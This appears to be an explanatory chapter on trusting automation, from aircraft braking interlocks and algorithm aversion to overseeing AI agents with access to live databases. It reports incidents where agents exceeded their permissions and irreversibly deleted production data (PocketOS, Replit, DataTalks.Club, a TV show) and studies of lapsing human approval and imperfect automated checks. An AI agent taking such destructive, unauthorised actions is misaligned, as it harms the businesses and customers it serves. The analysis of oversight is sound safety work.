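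On 14 September 1993, an interlock of this kind delayed the braking of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw. The aircraft landed fast, in rain and with a tailwind. Its right wheels touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Its left wheels touched nine seconds later, when only about 1,275 metres of runway remained. The computer allowed reverse thrust only when both main legs of the landing gear carried enough weight. The spoilers, wing panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels, needed either that weight or fast-spinning wheels, and the wheels were sliding on the water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

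Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind, but they also cited the design features that had limited the braking. The pilots knew they were on the runway before the computer detected it. A bypass might have let them brake sooner, but they would have had only seconds to use it, and a bypass that works on the runway might also work in the air. Changing the conditions was a better solution, and engineers later reduced the weight that the landing gear had to carry before the computer registered a landing. There is still a good case for the interlock after the Warsaw accident, but its designers should have found a more reliable way to detect that the aircraft was on the ground than checking whether both landing gear legs were loaded.

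### When people reject a computer that would help

People can also lose the protection of automation through what researchers call disuse, which means ignoring or switching off automation that would have improved the result.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that seeing a computer make mistakes can lead people to reject its forecasts. In one experiment, people predicted how well business students would do, and could stake a bonus on either a human forecast or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, and concluded that people lose confidence in a computer more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. The FAA's standard similarly notes that trust is harder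 to regain after a failure than to build at first.

In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because most of these participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. National security professionals relied on the advice less than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

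Dietvorst and his co-authors also found a partial remedy. In experiments published in 2018, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A designer could therefore set a fixed limit on human control, such as letting a sales manager change a computer's forecast by up to 5 per cent. Allowing this small adjustment may make people more willing to accept the automation.

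Distrust after a mistake is sometimes justified, however, because the mistake is evidence that the program may be unreliable. Suppose a new program is equally likely to be a good one, wrong in 5 per cent of cases, or a bad one, wrong in 25 per cent. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is bad rises from 50 to 83 per cent, and the user should expect about 22 per cent of its later answers to be wrong. Someone who is wrong in 15 per cent of cases should then stop relying on it. If instead the program gives 20 right answers before its first mistake, the chance that it is bad is about 4 per cent and its expected error rate is about 6 per cent, so the same person should keep using it.

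Rejecting a computer after one mistake is reasonable when its record is short or its mistakes could be disastrous, as with the original MCAS. Rejecting it is disuse when a long record shows that it does better than the person who would replace it. Users can tell which case they are in only if they know both records, so a forecasting program should show its past accuracy next to its users' accuracy on the same kind of case.

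## An AI agent with access to live systems, worked through step by step

A company can judge an AI agent by its record too, but an agent acts as well as advises, so a mistake may do damage before anyone compares the figures. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through many steps, rather than stopping after it answers a question as a chatbot does. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes newer products that can write and run code, manage files and work across several applications. After each command, the software feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command.

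The person who gives the instruction chooses few of these commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's own programming agent, Claude Code. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

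Suppose a company runs online bookings for 300 veterinary clinics and wants an agent to maintain its database. The agent would look for faults, test repairs on a copy and prepare changes to the live database. Pet owners sometimes ask the company to delete their records.

### Dividing the agent's work

No single level of autonomy suits the agent's whole job, because the job's functions differ as much as the pain pump's do. Four of the ordered questions matter most here: whether a person has time to act, how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, and who has to answer for it.

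| Function | Time for a person to act | Harm from a mistake | Can people undo it? | Who answers for it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Too little to read them all | Low, unless private data leaks | A leak, no | Security manager, who sets the access | Agent alone, with read-only access |
| Editing the test copy | Plenty | Low | Yes, with a fresh copy | Engineer who set the task | Agent alone |
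| Releasing a change | Usually hours | High, because it reaches every clinic | Mostly | Engineer who approves it | Agent prepares, engineer approves, program watches |
| Deleting customer data | Days | Very high | Only during a waiting period | Data manager | Person decides, fixed program carries it out |
| Stopping the agent | Sometimes under a second | Low if needless, high if late | Yes, by restarting it | Engineer on duty | Any engineer or an automatic limit |

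Logs are the records that software keeps of its own activity. The company's servers might write 50,000 lines a day, and if the agent overlooks a fault in them, the company is no worse off than if nobody had looked. But the logs may contain passwords or pet owners' addresses, so a program should remove these first. An attacker could also plant instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), so the agent should not hold credentials for anything valuable while it reads.

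The agent can edit the test copy freely as long as it is separate. The copy should contain invented customers, and nothing in it should give access to the live database.

A release needs more people because a mistake reaches all 300 clinics at once. Engineers can restore the old version, but they may lose bookings that clinics made in the meantime. The change can usually wait an hour, so an engineer has time to judge whether it does what the clinics need. After the release, a program can monitor the error rate and restore the old version faster than the engineer could.

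Deletion is different again, because nobody can reverse it once the record is erased. A person should check that the request comes from the customer and that no law requires the company to keep the record. An ordinary program with fixed rules can then hide the record at once and erase it 14 days later. The agent may help find the record, but the company doesn't need to give it the ability to erase anything.

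People alone can't be relied on to stop the agent. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code erased some 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, an engineer who took 20 seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 9,300 files. A program set to cut off the agent after 100 deletions would have acted in about a fifth of a second.

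Any engineer should also be able to stop the agent without giving a reason, because a needless stop only delays some work. The stop should cancel the agent's access to the company's systems, because a message telling the agent to stop would work only if the agent complied. Engineers should also write each database change so that it takes effect completely or not at all. Stopping the agent partway through a change then leaves the database as it was before that change.

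### What it costs to approve everything

The company could instead have an engineer approve every action. The burden is easy to calculate:

approval time = number of requests × time per request

At 20 seconds each, 200 requests a day take 67 minutes, and 2,000 take just over 11 hours. If each instruction sets off ten actions that all need approval, the engineer reaches 200 requests after 20 instructions. An engineer with one hour a day for approvals could spend the full 20 seconds on 180 of the 2,000 requests and approve the rest unread, or spend 1.8 seconds on each. Either way, the engineer would approve most requests without properly checking them.

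Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test this, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. It gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out.

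| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Either of the two | 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed, so requiring both approvals would have added almost nothing to the check. The share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

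These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer guarding a real database would probably do better. The automated check may do worse outside the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the developers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. Anthropic says the check is no replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

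Users do pay attention to approval requests that are worth making. They rejected only 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. Rejecting it also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started.

Users seem to approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

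Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving to monitoring. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). These data don't show how many dangerous actions the experienced users caught.

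The same study suggests that the company should spend its engineers' time on irreversible actions. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 2,000 actions a day would include 16 irreversible ones, which an engineer could review in 80 minutes at five minutes each. The 0.8 per cent figure is rough, since an AI model classified the actions and couldn't see every customer's systems. The company would also have to identify its own irreversible actions beforehand, which is harder than counting them later.

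### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. Afterwards, some car rental firms could not find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

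No one was asked to approve the deletion, and several other safeguards were also missing. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. Railway offered keys limited to a single project, but the key the agent used gave access to everything in the customer's account, because the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface, which deleted the storage immediately. The command also made the backups appear to be gone.

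Railway recovered the data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups, changes that don't require a better agent or a more attentive customer.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but they did not stop it. Written rules had failed similarly in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze protects data only if the system blocks commands that would change it, and Replit's system evidently did not block them.

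When PocketOS's founder asked the agent to explain what it had done, it wrote an apology listing the rules it had broken. The apology is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a convincing one whatever the cause. A record of the agent's commands and the key's permissions is more useful to an investigator.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the live systems and backups of a third company, the online course provider DataTalks.Club, during a server move. The cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the founder then added backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and deletion protection, but did not change the agent.

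PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were lucky that their providers could recover the data. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) says that the agent had access to the production server and that the season can't air. If these reports are right, the agent's mistake was much like the others, but nobody could reverse it.

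These cases show how agents destroy data, but not how often. Nobody has counted the agents that did similar work without an accident.

### Limits that need nobody's attention

The veterinary company could have prevented all these deletions, or made them harmless, without asking anyone to read requests. Suppose its agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 would destroy live data, which is one every five days. If approvers caught 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers did, one would get through about every six days. With a check that caught 89 per cent, one would get through about every 45 days. A key that can't delete live data would stop them all unless the agent found another key, so the company also has to search its files for forgotten keys, like the one at PocketOS.

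Backups limit the harm when a permission turns out to be too wide. If the company copies the database every hour, it can lose at most an hour of bookings to a deletion, provided that the copy works and the agent can't reach it. The company should keep the copies under a separate account and regularly restore one, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

Spending limits protect against a mistake that is harmless once but expensive when repeated. Suppose a faulty loop makes the agent rent a new server every minute, at $4 an hour each, and nobody notices for eight hours. By then it has rented 480 servers, which have run for an average of four hours each, and the bill is $7,680. A $200 limit would stop the spending after about 77 minutes. The limit has to block further spending, which Knight Capital's did not, because an alert at night may reach nobody.

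Narrow limits also block useful work, and people who get tired of this tend to remove them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. For 5 per cent of users the rule covered every command, and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad. An engineer who has to ask for wider access three times a day will eventually ask for access to everything, so the company should make narrow keys easy to get and have them expire after the task.

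An automated check interrupts people less than manual approval does. The one Anthropic tested wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, which would be about eight a day out of 2,000. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it hands over to a person. Since August 2026, such a check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans. The veterinary company could use one for everyday commands alongside narrow keys and backups, since even a check that catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands misses about one in nine.

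### Whether agents weaken their own oversight

People still matter in this design, because they approve releases, decide on deletions and take over when the agent fails. Their knowledge also affects how well the agent works. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, an AI model rated how much each user knew about the task and whether the session achieved its goal:

| User's knowledge of the task | At least partly successful | Successful, with evidence such as passed tests |
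|---|---|---|
| Novice | 77% | 15% |
| Intermediate or higher | 91–92% | 28–33% |

The last column understates reliability, because some work succeeds without leaving such evidence. The sessions ended in April 2026, so newer models may do better. Still, about one in 12 sessions with a knowledgeable user did not succeed even in part, which is too many for a company that plans to release the results without review.

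Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that agents erode the knowledge and attention people need to oversee them. In their account, an agent produces more plans, commands and results than its user can follow, so the user begins to approve out of habit. Over months, the user does less of the underlying work and becomes worse at judging it. Developers who train agents on users' approvals may then reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary, which makes careful review rarer still.

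The evidence for these steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment. Older work on complacency supports the first two steps well, as does the finding that the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. But those testers may only have been tired, and a night's sleep might have restored their attention.

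Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews show that developers settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight, but can't show that anyone's skill declined.

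Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting decline comes mainly from studies of other kinds of AI use and from developers' own accounts. The skill studies described earlier give reason for concern, especially about learners, but they did not include people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues call the last step, the training loop, a potential one. The hypothesis is reasonable because other studies have found that users prefer models that agree with them, but nobody has shown that tired approvers produce this loop.

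A company could adopt many of the paper's proposals even if the decline turns out to be small. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, and would judge related changes together instead of one by one. Managers would plant known errors in the agent's work, and a reviewer who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. Staff would regularly do the work without AI. Approvals would come only from people who don't benefit from them.

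Some of the proposals are new and untested, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

Companies that make agents argue that requiring constant approval loses much of the benefit and can itself cause errors. Writing for Cursor, which makes the agent used at PocketOS, Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people who get too many requests stop reading them carefully. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor the agent and step in. It also reports that business users who adopted its automated check submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. Both companies profit from agents that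 run with fewer interruptions, and teams that adopted the check may have been busier to begin with. But the experiment with the testers supports their main point, as does the volume of requests, 2,000 a day.

The two sides disagree less about approvals than it seems, because Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgment. They disagree more about how using agents will affect people. The paper considers the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often several steps ahead. The rise in interruptions among experienced users hints at some adaptation, but a company can't tell from this rise whether its own engineers are adapting or losing their skills, so it has to test them.

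### Reviewing the agent after release

The veterinary company should start by logging near misses, meaning actions that would have caused harm if something hadn't stopped them. Anthropic keeps such a log for its own staff's agents, including one that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Each entry should record what stopped the action. The design worked if a key with limited permissions blocked a deletion, but if an engineer only happened to glance at the screen, the company should treat the near miss as seriously as an accident.

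Engineers need to practice taking over from the agent. Every three months, a manager could cut off the agent without warning, halfway through a release on the test copy, and time how long the engineer on duty takes to find out what has changed and restore service. In some drills, the agent's last status report should be wrong, because an engineer who trusts a wrong report may repair the wrong thing.

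The company would measure unaided skill by having each engineer diagnose a few planted faults without AI, before deploying the agent and every six months afterwards. It should also plant mistakes in the changes that engineers review, because an engineer who can repair a database may still approve a bad release without reading it.

Managers should decide in advance which results would change the agent's authority. Otherwise they may explain away a bad result because the agent saves money, or withdraw a useful agent after one embarrassing mistake. The company might choose these thresholds:

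| Measure | Result needed to widen authority | Result that narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that harm clinics | None in the last 300 | Any that nobody can undo, or three in 100 |
| Near misses | A planned guard stopped every one | Luck stopped any of them |
| Planted mistakes that reviewers catch | At least 80% | Less than 60% |
| Time to take over in a drill | Under 15 minutes for every engineer | Over 30 minutes for any engineer |
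| Unaided diagnosis | No worse than before the agent | A fall of a fifth that persists on a retest |

Widening the agent's authority would require every result in the middle column, but any one result in the last column would be enough to narrow it. Widening is harder because the clinics could lose their data if the agent's authority is narrowed too late, while a delay in widening it wastes some of the engineers' time.

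The first threshold is high because a short record without harm is weak evidence of safety. After 40 releases without harm, the true rate of harmful releases could still be as high as 7 per cent. Lowering that limit to about 1 per cent would take 300 releases without harm, as with the 300 crews testing an override. At ten releases a week, 300 releases would take 30 weeks.

Even then, the agent should gain authority over one function at a time. It might first release small changes without approval, such as corrections to the wording of a reminder. A good record with small changes is little evidence that the agent can safely change the structure of the database, and it is no reason to let the agent erase customer records.

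Updating the underlying model complicates this, because the agent built its record with the old version. If every update reset the count to zero, the agent might never reach 300 releases. The company could instead have the new version repeat a sample of past tasks on the test copy, including those that led to near misses. The new version would keep the old one's authority only if it did at least as well, and an engineer would still approve its first releases.
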